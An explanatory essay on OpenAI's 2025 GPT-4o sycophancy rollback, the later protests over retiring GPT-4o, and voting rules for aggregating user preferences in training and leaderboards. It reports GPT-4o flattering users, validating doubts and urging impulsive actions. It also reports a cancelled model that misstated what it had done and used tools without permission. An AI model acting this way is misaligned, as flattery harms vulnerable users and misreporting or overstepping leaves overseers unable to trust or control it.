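OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on 24 April and finished the next day, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company had improved the model's "intelligence and personality". Users quickly complained about unearned praise. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

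Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Fortune reported that Altman posted on Tuesday afternoon that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would hopefully get it later that day.

The most vocal users complained, and they may not have been typical. OpenAI said that by Sunday the model clearly wasn't meeting its expectations, but it didn't say that the average user had come to dislike HH. It may well have withdrawn a version that most users preferred. If so, the company was right to ignore the majority, and the A/B test had measured users' preferences correctly.

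The rollback also didn't remove all the sycophancy. OpenAI's default went back to GG, a version from late March and one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had described as too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept GG because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

### The protest over GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable". A team from Stanford University and the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media later found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

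Many users found the new model cold. The backlash was also about how OpenAI made the change, which, as Platformer noted, cut off access to GPT-4o immediately. One user wrote on Reddit that the upgrade had "killed off someone I have grown to appreciate as a friend". OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, but restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers.

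In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". According to four employees who spoke to the *Times*, he wrote that the company was facing the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a list of goals, one of which was to raise daily users by 5% by the end of the year. That month Altman said OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could make ChatGPT friendlier again.

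Altman declared a "code red" on 1 December, two weeks after Google released its Gemini 3 model, as Goldman (2025) reported in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*. *The Wall Street Journal*, which obtained more of his memo, reported in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) that he told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". As an example, he said "we should be at the top of things like LM arena".

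Schechner and colleagues also reported that OpenAI had used such signals before. ChatGPT showed users two answers side by side millions of times a day, and OpenAI turned their choices into a training signal. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily this way barely improved on the company's internal tests of science and reasoning, but one that OpenAI entered anonymously on Arena did far better than expected. One person who worked on the model called the effect on daily users a "'wow' bump". Some staff had warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe.

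User preferences had therefore shaped GPT-4o long before the thumbs signal of April 2025, which may help explain why going back one version didn't get rid of the sycophancy. OpenAI told the *Journal* that it had since adjusted its training to keep user feedback from becoming too powerful, and that it balances this feedback with expert review and extensive testing. A year later, OpenAI had no model in the top fifteen of Arena's text rankings, though it may no longer have been aiming for first place.

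OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, as it had announced on 29 January (OpenAI, 2026). Other developers could still build products with the model. The company said it had brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It added that their feedback had since shaped newer models and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

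That figure probably understates how popular the model was among people who could use it. Only paying subscribers had access, and they had to select it instead of the default. If OpenAI counted all users and, say, one in twenty was paying, 0.1% of users would be 2% of subscribers. The number of people who used the model is also uncertain. Fortune (2026) estimated about 100,000, assuming ChatGPT had 100 million daily users. If the percentage referred to the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025, the number would be 800,000.

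OpenAI restored GPT-4o because a small group of users felt strongly about it, and later withdrew it partly because that group was small. Protest shows how strongly people feel, but it favours those who can make themselves heard. In August, subscribers got the model back, while free users who were equally attached to it had to pay or do without.

### Which of its promises did OpenAI keep?

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases, and it later published results of such tests. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian article from October 2026, reports OpenAI's finding that sycophantic answers fell from 14.5% for GPT-4o to less than 6% for GPT-5 in targeted tests. In early measurements of real use, excessive agreement fell by 69% among free users and 75% among subscribers. OpenAI made these measurements itself, but the protests over GPT-5's coldness suggest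 that users noticed a real change.

OpenAI also promised to announce even subtle updates and to list their known limitations. It has announced at least some of these updates. Its release notes describe a January 2026 change that made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational and a May 2026 change to the style of GPT-5.5 Instant, but neither entry lists known limitations of the new behaviour.

OpenAI also introduced the choice of personalities it had promised in its first statement. Users can now select a style such as "friendly" or "candid" and adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm. People who liked GPT-4o's manner can have more of it without making it everyone's default, but a user who wants flattery may choose a setting that provides it.

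The most important promise was to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even when the A/B test looked good. By early December 2026, OpenAI had not publicly reported blocking a release over sycophancy, but in September it had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, over other behaviour. According to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, the model did worse than its predecessor in two areas: it wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it sometimes went ahead with a task or used outside tools without asking the user's permission.

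The promise covered deception, so the Astra cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI took the promise seriously. But the cancelled model had performed poorly on OpenAI's own alignment tests, so the decision doesn't show what the company would do with another model like HH, which had good test results, pleased users and worried only some of the expert testers.

Outsiders also can't check how OpenAI makes such decisions. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the cancellation but argued that these choices shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process.

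### The satisfied, the harmed and the attached

At least three groups had a stake in how agreeable GPT-4o was, and each became visible to OpenAI in a different way.

| Group | What revealed it | What could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Many users who mildly liked the update | The A/B test, through users' preferences and daily return rates | Complaints on social media |
| A few users who came to harm | Emails to executives, press investigations, lawsuits and, later, searches of conversations | Ratings and return rates |
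| A few users who were strongly attached to GPT-4o | Protests, and later the share who selected the model each day | Averages across all users |

OpenAI didn't publish how much users preferred HH, so calling the preference mild is partly a guess. But most users had little reason to feel strongly about a slightly warmer default.

The second group is the hardest to count. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Nobody has shown that HH, the April update, caused these crises. It was the default for only a few days, and Altman and other executives had been getting strange emails since March from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The cases are therefore better evidence about ChatGPT's general behaviour in 2025 than about HH.

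After GPT-5's release, OpenAI looked for such users directly by analysing a sample of conversations. It found possible signs of psychosis or mania in only 0.07% of users, but that is equivalent to 560,000 people. It also found potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%, or about 1.2 million. These figures don't measure how many people the chatbot harmed, because some would have been ill anyway, and OpenAI says the causal role of AI is unresolved.

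An ordinary A/B test would almost certainly miss harm on this scale. Suppose 100,000 users get a new version and 100,000 keep the old one, and crises occur among 140 users in the first group and 70 in the second. Even if the additional 70 all switched from approval to disapproval, approval would fall by only 0.07 percentage points. If about half of users approve and each gives one rating, chance alone typically moves the difference between the groups by about 0.22 points. Counting crises directly would be much more sensitive, since chance is very unlikely to produce a rise from 70 to 140.

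The users in crisis might also have raised the new version's score. Some of the people in the *Times* investigation came back every day and talked to ChatGPT for hours. A company that tracks whether users return each day would count them as satisfied customers. At the time of the April update, OpenAI's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, and the company wasn't searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

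OpenAI did have one early warning about heavy use. With researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, it had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used the chatbot daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. The finding doesn't prove that heavy use caused the harm, since loneliness may have led people to use ChatGPT more, but it is a good reason not to treat more use as evidence of more benefit.

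The safety researchers suggested reminding people to take a break during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. The company dropped the idea and revived it only months later, after reports of how badly some users had been affected.

Users can be strongly attached to a model without being harmed by it. A user who misses GPT-4o's style in creative writing has lost something useful, and one who relied on it for company may have been better or worse off for it. Some attached users were probably harmed, but neither the protests nor the share of users on GPT-4o each day shows how many. So OpenAI couldn't tell from the strength of the protest whether restoring the model was good for the people who demanded it.

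### Why did OpenAI release the update?

OpenAI's own account supports the view that it measured the wrong thing. Its release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company conceded that its A/B tests lacked the signals to reveal the problem in enough detail. Such a test was possible, since its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. But even with better measurements, OpenAI would have had to decide how to act on them. When it later made its model less sycophantic, many users objected, and it had to decide how far to give in to them.

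There is equally direct evidence that OpenAI weighed its information badly. It had heard the testers' doubts before the launch, and it later described the release as "the wrong call". However, expert testers may often dislike changes that turn out to be harmless, and nobody has published how often their doubts about earlier updates proved justified.

Even so, the A/B result was a poor reason to dismiss the testers' doubts. Suppose one update in ten is seriously sycophantic, and testers object to 80% of those and 20% of the others. An objection then raises the chance that an update is sycophantic from 10% to about 31%. If users like sycophantic updates as often as the others, a favourable A/B test leaves that chance at 31%. The managers seem to have treated users' approval as evidence against the testers' concern, but they should have expected that approval even if the testers were right.

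The evidence that commercial pressure decided the matter is more circumstantial. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team, and HH did well on it. Schechner and colleagues report that OpenAI displayed GPT-4o's contribution to daily user numbers on internal dashboards and praised it in staff meetings. OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement" and tracks return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

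No published document or witness account shows that executives recognized HH as harmful and released it anyway to increase use. The company withdrew HH within days and in August made a less agreeable model the default. Those decisions are hard to explain if it cared only about keeping people in the app. The evidence of commercial pressure is much stronger for the autumn of 2025, when Turley set a growth target in response to competition and Altman asked for better use of user signals. In April, such pressure probably mattered most before anyone discussed HH, because it had already made return rates one of the measures the company used to judge updates.

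## Which voting rules would choose a single model better?

When OpenAI made its default model less agreeable, some users gained and others lost. Who loses depends partly on the rule that turns users' preferences into a decision. Suppose 100 users rank three versions of a model:

| Users | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | C |
| 35 | B | C | A |
| 25 | C | A | B |

Plurality voting counts only first choices and picks A. Borda's rule, which gives the same ranking as a Bradley–Terry fit, picks B, with a score of 0.55 against 0.525 for A and 0.425 for C. Majority preferences form a cycle, since 65 of the 100 users prefer A to B, 75 prefer B to C, and 60 prefer C to A. Whichever version the company releases, at least 60 users would have preferred the same alternative.

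### How to calculate a maximal lottery

A maximal lottery chooses at random, with probabilities that no other option or mixture beats in votes on average. To find them, first turn the majorities into leads. A leads B by 65 − 35 = 30 votes, B leads C by 50, and C leads A by 20. If the lottery picks the three versions with probabilities a, b and c, its average lead over each of them is

- over A: 20c − 30b
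- over B: 30a − 50c
- over C: 50b − 20a

None of the three leads may be negative. Any lottery ties with itself, so their average, weighted by a, b and c, must be zero. If all three probabilities are above zero, each lead must therefore be zero. The third line then gives b = 0.4a and the second gives c = 0.6a. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the lottery picks A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%.

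With more options, a computer can solve the same problem by linear programming, a standard method for optimizing under constraints. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery picks it every time, even if that winner beats each rival by only 51 to 49.

To see what users get, suppose a first choice is worth 1 to a user, a second choice 0.5 and a third choice nothing.

| Rule | Chance of A, B, C | Value to the 40 | Value to the 35 | Value to the 25 | Average |
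|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 100%, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.525 |
| Borda | 0, 100%, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Maximal lottery | 50%, 20%, 30% | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| Best for the worst-off group | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Nash welfare | 38%, 43%, 18% | 0.6 | 0.525 | 0.375 | 0.518 |
| In proportion to first choices | 40%, 35%, 25% | 0.575 | 0.475 | 0.45 | 0.509 |

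The equal mix guarantees every group 0.5. No mixture can guarantee more, because each version gives the three groups a total of 1.5. The maximal lottery is unbeaten in votes, but that doesn't make it fair or best for users on average. It is less even than the equal mix, giving the group of 35 much less than the smaller group of 25, and its average is below Borda's.

The lottery handles exact copies well. If the company adds an exact copy of C, the two share C's 30% and nothing else changes. But Halpern and colleagues point out that near-clones can alter the lottery, however close the resemblance. Suppose A beats B by 50.1% to 49.9%, so the lottery always picks A. The company then adds A2, a near-clone of A that beats A and loses to B by the same margin. The three options now form a cycle with equal leads, and B's chance rises from zero to a third.

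### Nash learning from human feedback

A chatbot can write far more answers than anyone could list in a table of leads. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed training a model towards the lottery instead, in a process with four steps:

1. Developers train a preference model on pairwise comparisons. Unlike a reward model, it takes in two answers to a request and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first.
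2. The model in training writes an answer, and a rival model writes another.
3. The preference model's estimate becomes the reward, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model.
4. Developers adjust the model to make winning answers more likely, update the rival, and repeat.

The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. Here, that means no other model would win more than half the comparisons after accounting for the drift penalty. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proved that without the penalty, this equilibrium is the maximal lottery if people with no preference between two answers choose at random.

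A preference model also avoids one weakness of Borda scores because it estimates each pair directly. In principle, an answer's result against one rival doesn't depend on which other rivals it faced. With limited data, the estimates will still be worse for pairs unlike those raters saw.

The results depend on which rival the model trains against. Munos and colleagues recommend a blend of the current model and the starting model, and they prove that training against it converges to the equilibrium if developers can set every answer's probability separately. They tested several blends on text summarization, with Google's PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The best blend, which gave the starting model a weight of one eighth, produced a model that beat one trained with ordinary RLHF in 59.8% of comparisons. A model trained only against the fixed starting model won 14.8%. Munos and colleagues caution that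 the comparison with RLHF isn't fair, because the two methods used different learned models of what people prefer. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) later identified a possible instability when a model trains against itself, and proposed a more stable version.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues ran a simpler test, in which Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, had to name a favourite colour. They simulated 2,048 comparisons from a population in which three fifths ranked blue over red over green and the rest ranked red over green over blue. RLHF produced a model that nearly always named red, the Borda winner, while a form of Nash learning produced one that nearly always named blue, the majority's first choice. With green removed, both methods led to blue. With cyclic preferences, RLHF settled on one arbitrary colour, while Nash learning produced a model that named each colour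 about a third of the time.

The test confirms that the training follows the theory, but blue isn't clearly the better answer. If first, second and third choices are worth 1, 0.5 and 0, red gives this population an average of 0.7 and blue 0.6.

### Why Nash learning has the best worst case

The strongest argument for Nash learning is that its distortion, or worst-case loss of welfare, equals the maximal lottery's, the lowest any rule can guarantee when each user casts one vote. The proof by Gölz and colleagues is short.

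It starts from the mix of answers with the highest average welfare. The developer doesn't know what this mix is, but the lottery at least ties with every mix, so it gets at least half the votes against this one. The next step connects votes to welfare. At the earlier sharpness of about 4.6,

lottery's share of votes − 0.5 ≤ 1.149 × lottery's welfare − 0.49 × best mix's welfare

The number 1.149 is the fastest rate at which extra value can raise a user's chance of voting for an answer, which occurs when two answers are almost equally good. The number 0.49 is how much the largest possible difference in value raises that chance, from 50% to 99%. Since the left side can't be negative, the best mix provides at most 1.149 / 0.49, or about 2.34, times as much welfare as the lottery.

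A Borda winner only needs a better average against the whole field than the other options have, so the proof for Borda's rule has to compare the winner with the field and then the field with the best option. Each comparison introduces a factor of 2.34, so Borda's upper limit contains the square of that factor.

Nash learning keeps its guarantee no matter which pairs the developer chose to compare, as long as every pair has some chance of appearing. The guarantee also holds under any limit on drift, provided the benchmark is the best model within that limit. RLHF has no comparable protection. But the guarantee concerns the worst case, and a rule with a better worst case can do worse on an ordinary population, as the lottery did with the 100 users.

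### What a lottery would mean for users

A model trained by Nash learning is already a lottery, because chatbots choose their words partly at random and can answer the same request differently. A company with three finished versions, A, B and C, could get a similar result by sending 50% of requests to A, 20% to B and 30% to C.

If the company draws a version for every request, the assistant's tone may change mid-conversation. Drawing once per conversation would fix that, but a user who likes B would still get it in only one conversation in five. The company could also assign each user a version permanently. In the electorate of 100, an average of 34.5% would then get their first choice and another 34.5% their last.

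The experiments on Nash learning used AI judges and simulated voters, so they don't show whether real users would accept a lottery. Companies already assign users to versions at random in A/B tests, but those tests end, and many participants don't know they are in one. The protests over GPT-4o suggest that people who are attached to a model's manner would resent losing it in a draw. Equal odds would be a weak defence if the company could have let users choose for themselves. Users seem more likely to accept a lottery where they see variety as a benefit, such as when they ask for story ideas.

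### Helping the worst-off group first

A company can protect minorities more directly by choosing the model under which the worst-off group does best. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) turns this principle into a training method. The method requires a record of which comparisons came from the same user and the number of groups to look for, but not who belongs to which group.

The method starts with one reward model per group. It assigns each user to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each reward model on its assigned users, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. The developer then trains the chatbot in rounds, each time finding the group with the lowest average reward and adjusting the chatbot to raise that reward, with the usual penalty for drifting from the original model.

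Chakraborty and colleagues first tried this by having GPT-2, a small older model, write film reviews. Four fifths of the simulated preferences were for positive reviews and one fifth were for short ones. Ordinary RLHF made the reviews positive but not short, while the new method made them both.

They then used GPT-4 to play users with opposing tastes and trained a larger model, Tulu2-7B. A single reward model predicted the minority's choices correctly 70% of the time when the groups were equal in size, but only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing, when the majority was ten times as large. The method for the worst-off group sorted all users correctly after four rounds. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's tastes, preferred the trained model to the original in three such experiments.

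| Experiment | Majority, single reward at 10 to 1 | Minority, single reward at 10 to 1 | Same two groups, worst-off method |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55.1% | 45.1% | 57.5% and 60.0% |
| Second | 54.0% | 46.0% | 54.5% and 56.0% |
| Third | 56.0% | 45.0% | 57.8% and 55.6% |

The minority gained about 10 to 15 percentage points and the majority lost nothing. However, the test used only 50 requests, and GPT-4 both simulated the users and judged the results. The groups' preferences may also have been compatible, since a review can be both positive and short.

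When users' wishes do conflict, the rule can greatly reduce average welfare. Suppose 99% of users get a welfare of 0.9 from model A and 0.5 from model B, while the other 1% get 0.4 from A and 0.5 from B. The rule picks B, which lowers average welfare from 0.895 to 0.5 to give that 1% an extra 0.1 each.

Applying the rule also requires knowing which group is worst off. A reward model's scores, like Arena's, have no natural zero, so adding 10 points to all of one group's scores could make that group look well served. The developer first has to put the groups' scores on a common scale, which comparisons alone don't provide.

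### Nash welfare

Nash welfare is the product of everyone's utilities, and maximizing it is a compromise between helping the worst-off group and raising the average. It is not directly related to Nash learning, though both are named after John Nash. Halpern and colleagues give an example in which one answer is worth 2 to everyone, while another is worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but with two users the products are 4 and 3, so maximizing Nash welfare selects the answer that everyone values equally.

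Among the 100 users, any single version leaves one group with nothing, so the product is zero. The best mixture picks A about 38% of the time, B 43% and C 18%. The groups then get 0.6, 0.525 and 0.375, exactly in proportion to their sizes. The average is higher than under the maximal lottery or the equal mix.

One vote per person doesn't provide enough information for this rule. If every user is indifferent between two answers, the vote splits evenly. It also splits evenly if half the users love the first answer and hate the second, and the other half feel the reverse. Asking each person twice can distinguish the two cases, because indifferent people will often contradict themselves.

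Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that, under mild conditions, a developer could identify the types of voter in a population from two comparisons per person, and then maximize any welfare measure. Asking people to pick the best of three answers can also work, and the time they take to decide may reveal how strongly they feel. These results concern what a developer could learn from users and don't test how a chatbot trained on Nash welfare would behave.

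The developer also has to decide what level of satisfaction counts as zero, because if any group's satisfaction with an answer is zero, the product is zero however much everyone else likes it.

### Answers in proportion to first choices

One way to make a model's answers reflect the population is to draw a user at random and give that user's favourite answer. Each answer then appears in proportion to the share of users who rank it first. Economists call this rule random dictatorship, and it gives nobody a reason to lie about their favourite.

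Pairwise percentages don't always show first choices. If half the users rank A, B, C and half rank C, B, A, every contest is a tie and nobody ranks B first. If half instead rank B, A, C and half rank C, A, B, every contest is still a tie, but half the users rank B first.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, work out which first-choice shares are consistent with the votes, and then choose probabilities close to those shares. In the electorate of 100, everyone who ranks A first votes for A in every contest, so A's share of first choices can't exceed 40%, its lowest vote share in any contest. By the same reasoning, B's share is at most 35% and C's at most 25%. These limits add up to 100%, so they must be the true shares. Usually the limits add up to more than 100%, which leaves a range of possible shares.

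The method guarantees each answer at least some fraction of its first-choice share. It also limits what a group can gain by voting dishonestly, because only a group that includes every user can force the model to give its favourite answer every time. RLHF and Nash learning lack both guarantees. Without a drift penalty, either one lets a 51–49 majority decide every answer, and the result would reverse if two users switched sides.

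Kim and colleagues tested the method on recommendation tasks and language models. Its main practical advantage is that it needs only anonymous pairwise votes, with no group labels or user histories. However, it is not guaranteed to choose a Condorcet winner, although developers can adjust a setting to move it towards that goal. It also considers only first choices, so an answer that everyone ranks second is not guaranteed to appear. As in the earlier example of short and long answers, matching the proportions of users' preferences can satisfy fewer users than always giving the majority's answer.

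### Ranking models with the fewest contradictions

A leaderboard has to rank all its models, and a maximal lottery can't do that because it may give most of them zero probability. The Kemeny–Young rule picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise preferences. In the electorate of 100, the order A, B, C contradicts 120 of the 300, fewer than any other order, so A comes first.

Checking every order soon becomes impossible, since 16 models already have about 21 trillion. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, replace the search with a gradual adjustment of ratings. Each vote adds a penalty of

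1 / (1 + e^((winner's rating − loser's rating) / τ))

The computer looks for the ratings with the smallest total penalty. A vote adds a penalty of almost 0 if the ratings clearly match it and almost 1 if they clearly contradict it, and τ controls how abruptly the penalty changes between the two. In a Bradley–Terry fit, the penalty for a contradicted vote keeps growing as the ratings move apart. Here it never exceeds 1, so a few lopsided contests can't outweigh a majority elsewhere.

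Lanctot and colleagues prove that a Condorcet winner gets the highest allowed rating if the computer finds the best solution. A majority prefers the Condorcet winner to each rival, so raising its rating reduces the penalty for more votes than it increases. But the computer can get stuck on a worse solution. The researchers tested the method on 12,680 sets of rankings from a public archive. When a set had a Condorcet winner, the method ranked it first in 92–100% of cases with up to 500 options, but in only 56% of cases with more. For sets of up to ten options, its rankings were very close to the exact Kemeny–Young rankings.

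It also works well with missing data. In simulated tournaments, it came closest to the true order when 59% or more of the possible pairs had never met. It was also tested on predicting games of Diplomacy, a strategy game for seven players, with data on 52,958 people. It put an average of 8.1 of the 21 pairs of players in each game in the wrong order, compared with 8.34 for Elo. A variant with a different penalty did slightly better, at 8.05, but it doesn't guarantee that a Condorcet winner comes first.

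Near-clones can still change the winner. If the company adds C2, which everyone ranks just below C, the best order for the 100 users changes from A, B, C to B, C, C2, A. The majority for C over A now counts twice, so B overtakes A even though no user has changed their mind.

The new method might not change Arena's ranking much, because cycles seem to matter little there. When one set of scores explains the votes, the two methods should rank the models in the same order.

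### Choosing a rule through the training penalty

Developers could use the same idea to change the voting rule inside RLHF by training the reward model with a different penalty. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) propose two such penalties in *Differential Voting*. Soft Kemeny has the same form as the penalty in Soft Condorcet Optimization. Soft Copeland is meant to reproduce Copeland's rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. It gives a limited bonus for ordering a pair correctly and slightly penalizes large gaps between scores.

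The proof for Soft Kemeny covers whole rankings, but the proof for Soft Copeland shows only that it matches the majority's preference on each pair considered separately. It doesn't show that adding up the penalties over many pairs gives Copeland's ranking. If the bonus switches sharply and the charge is negligible, the total penalty instead depends only on how many votes the ranking contradicts, which is the Kemeny–Young criterion. Both penalties should still favour a Condorcet winner where there is one.

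An and colleagues tested the penalties on artificial votes over five, seven and nine options, with a separate score for each option. Soft Kemeny came much closer to the Kemeny–Young ranking than the Bradley–Terry penalty did, and Soft Copeland usually found the Copeland winner when majorities were stable. They didn't train a language model, so it is unclear whether the differences would hold in a reward model that uses a shared formula to score unfamiliar answers.

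### How the rules compare

The table assumes that a rule can treat each option separately, which a reward model with a shared formula can't do.

| Rule | Picks a Condorcet winner | Effect of near-clones | Respects unanimity | Uses intensity | Protects minorities | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda (Bradley–Terry) | Not always | Can change the winner | Yes | Roughly | No guarantee | Anonymous pairwise votes |
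| Maximal lottery (Nash learning) | Yes | None from exact copies, but near-clones can matter | Yes | Only through users' inconsistent choices | No guarantee | Anonymous pairwise votes |
| Best for the worst-off group | Not always | None if utilities are known | Yes | Yes | Strongly, if it identifies the groups | Votes linked to users, and a common scale |
| Nash welfare | Not always | None if utilities are known | Yes | Yes | Partly | At least two linked votes per user, and a zero point |
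| Population-proportional | Not always, but adjustable | Not covered by its guarantees | Yes | No | Partly, by share of first choices | Anonymous pairwise votes |
| Kemeny–Young (Soft Condorcet Optimization) | Yes, if the computer finds the best ranking | Can change the winner | Yes | No | No guarantee | Anonymous pairwise votes, even with many pairs missing |

If a company must release one model and has only anonymous votes, the maximal lottery has the best welfare guarantee, but Borda's rule may serve a typical population as well or better. If the main concern is a minority that keeps losing, collecting two or more votes from each user would help more than changing how the company counts single votes.

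### Does anyone use these rules?

Researchers at Google DeepMind developed both Nash learning and Soft Condorcet Optimization, and Halpern and colleagues report that several newer training methods follow Nash learning's approach. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) used Soft Condorcet Optimization to rank game-playing algorithms, treating each of up to 360 games as a voter. But no leading AI company appears to have announced that it uses any of the table's alternatives to Borda's rule to choose its default chatbot. Companies publish little about these decisions, so some may have tried the alternatives privately.

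Arena still ranks models by Bradley–Terry scores. Gölz and colleagues suggest that maximal lotteries or Copeland's rule might measure models' usefulness better, but they leave the question open. Arena could easily test this by recounting the votes it already has. Maximizing Nash welfare or helping the worst-off group would be harder, because Arena would have to link votes to individual voters and learn how much each of them cares about the result.

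## Can one ranking or a set of models serve several groups at once?

A company that releases a single default model will disappoint some users, but a leaderboard lists many models, so a user who dislikes the first can try the second. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) ask when every large group of users can find a model it likes near the top of such a list.

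In two imaginary populations, users rank six models, A to F. In the divided population, 60% of users rank the models A, B, C, D, E, F, and the other 40% rank them in reverse order. The mixed population has ten groups of equal size, each with a different ranking, and all ten rankings put F fourth.

| | Divided population | Mixed population |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for A over B, A over C, B over C and so on | 60% each | 60% each |
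| Bradley–Terry ranking | A, B, C, D, E, F | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| Users whose favourite is in the top three | 60% | 100% |
| Users who prefer F to all of the top three | 40% | 0% |

The votes are identical, so a Bradley–Terry fit returns the same top three models for both populations. These three are an excellent shortlist for the mixed population, but they are the three models that 40% of users in the divided population like least.

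### Local stability

A shortlist of k models is locally stable if there is no model outside it that more than 1/k of users prefer to every model on it. The threshold is 1/k because, if all users have an equal share in the k places, a group that makes up 1/k of users is large enough to claim one.

The top three fail because the 40% who prefer F exceed the 33.3% limit. The top four and top five fail by more, because the limits drop to 25% and 20% and the same 40% prefer F. The top two pass because their limit is 50%. Moving F up to third place would make every cut-off pass.

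The shortlist A, B, F is also stable in the mixed population, but there it would replace the favourite of 20% of users with everyone's fourth choice. A leaderboard's operators can't tell whether F deserves the place without knowing whether the same people voted for F over A, over B and over C, which anonymous votes don't show.

A group of 40% of users might reasonably expect four places on a list of ten, but local stability guarantees it only one. Haghtalab and colleagues considered a stronger condition that gives larger groups more places, and proved that nobody can reliably check it for a shortlist of k models by asking each user to rank only k models at a time.

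### Building the shortlist round by round

Their method adapts an algorithm from research on electing committees:

1. Sample some users and calculate a random mix of lists, each using about half of the k places. The mix has to be hard to beat: for any outside model, the chance that a random user prefers it to everything on a random list is at most about 1 divided by the number of places on the list.
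2. Choose the list from the mix that leaves the fewest users dissatisfied. A user counts as satisfied if the best model on the chosen list is at least as good, for that user, as the best model on about a quarter of the lists in the mix.
3. Set the satisfied users aside and repeat the process for the rest, with half as many places.
4. Continue until all k places are full, then combine the lists.

A shortlist of eight would fill about four places in the first round, then two, one and one.

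The guarantee comes from adding up, round by round, the share of satisfied users who could still prefer some outside model to the chosen list. Any such user must also prefer that model to at least a quarter of the lists in the mix. The first round has k/2 places, so at most 4 × 2/k, or 8/k, of users can be in that position. The second round covers about a quarter as many users and has half as many places, so it adds 4/k. Later rounds add 2/k, 1/k and so on, for a total of about 16/k, which is 16 times the limit. Allowing for errors from sampling users raises the factor to 19 or more.

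To produce a full ranking, the researchers calculate separate shortlists of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 models and add the new names from each in turn. Wherever the ranking is cut off, the models above that point include a complete shortlist at least a quarter as long. This multiplies the factor by four, to about 64.

These guarantees are meaningless for short lists. A limit of 16/k on the share of users who prefer an outside model is 100% or more until k exceeds 16, and a limit of 64/k is 100% or more until k exceeds 64. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about a leaderboard's top five, or about any cut-off on a board of 20 models. The case for using the method there rests on its test results.

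It also requires many comparisons from each user. In one simulated run for a shortlist of five, the median user made 38 comparisons and the busiest made 98. For a full ranking, the median was 24. A simpler version, which adds one model at a time for the users who are still dissatisfied, needed a median of only 5. However, it sampled 74,150 users instead of 39,080 and has no strong guarantee. Voters on Arena have averaged fewer than four votes each, so only the simpler version looks feasible there. Arena would also have to choose each user's next pair of models based on that user's earlier votes.

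### What happened with simulated Arena users

The method picks its comparisons as it goes, so Haghtalab and colleagues couldn't run it on votes Arena had already collected and simulated voters instead. From a public set of about 140,000 Arena votes, they took the 20 highest-ranked models and the 20 largest categories of request, and fitted a separate Bradley–Terry ranking for each category. Each simulated user belonged to one category and held its ranking with random changes, and a dispersion setting controlled how large those changes were.

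| Dispersion within each category | Cut-offs where Bradley–Terry broke local stability | Cut-offs where either new ranking did |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (nearly identical users) | Top 4 and top 5 | None |
| 0.5 | Top 5 | None |
| 0.9 (nearly random users) | None | None |

Both new rankings did far better than the theorem requires, and the simpler version did slightly better than the one with the guarantee. At a dispersion of 0.9, users are so varied that Bradley–Terry excludes no model that a large group agrees on.

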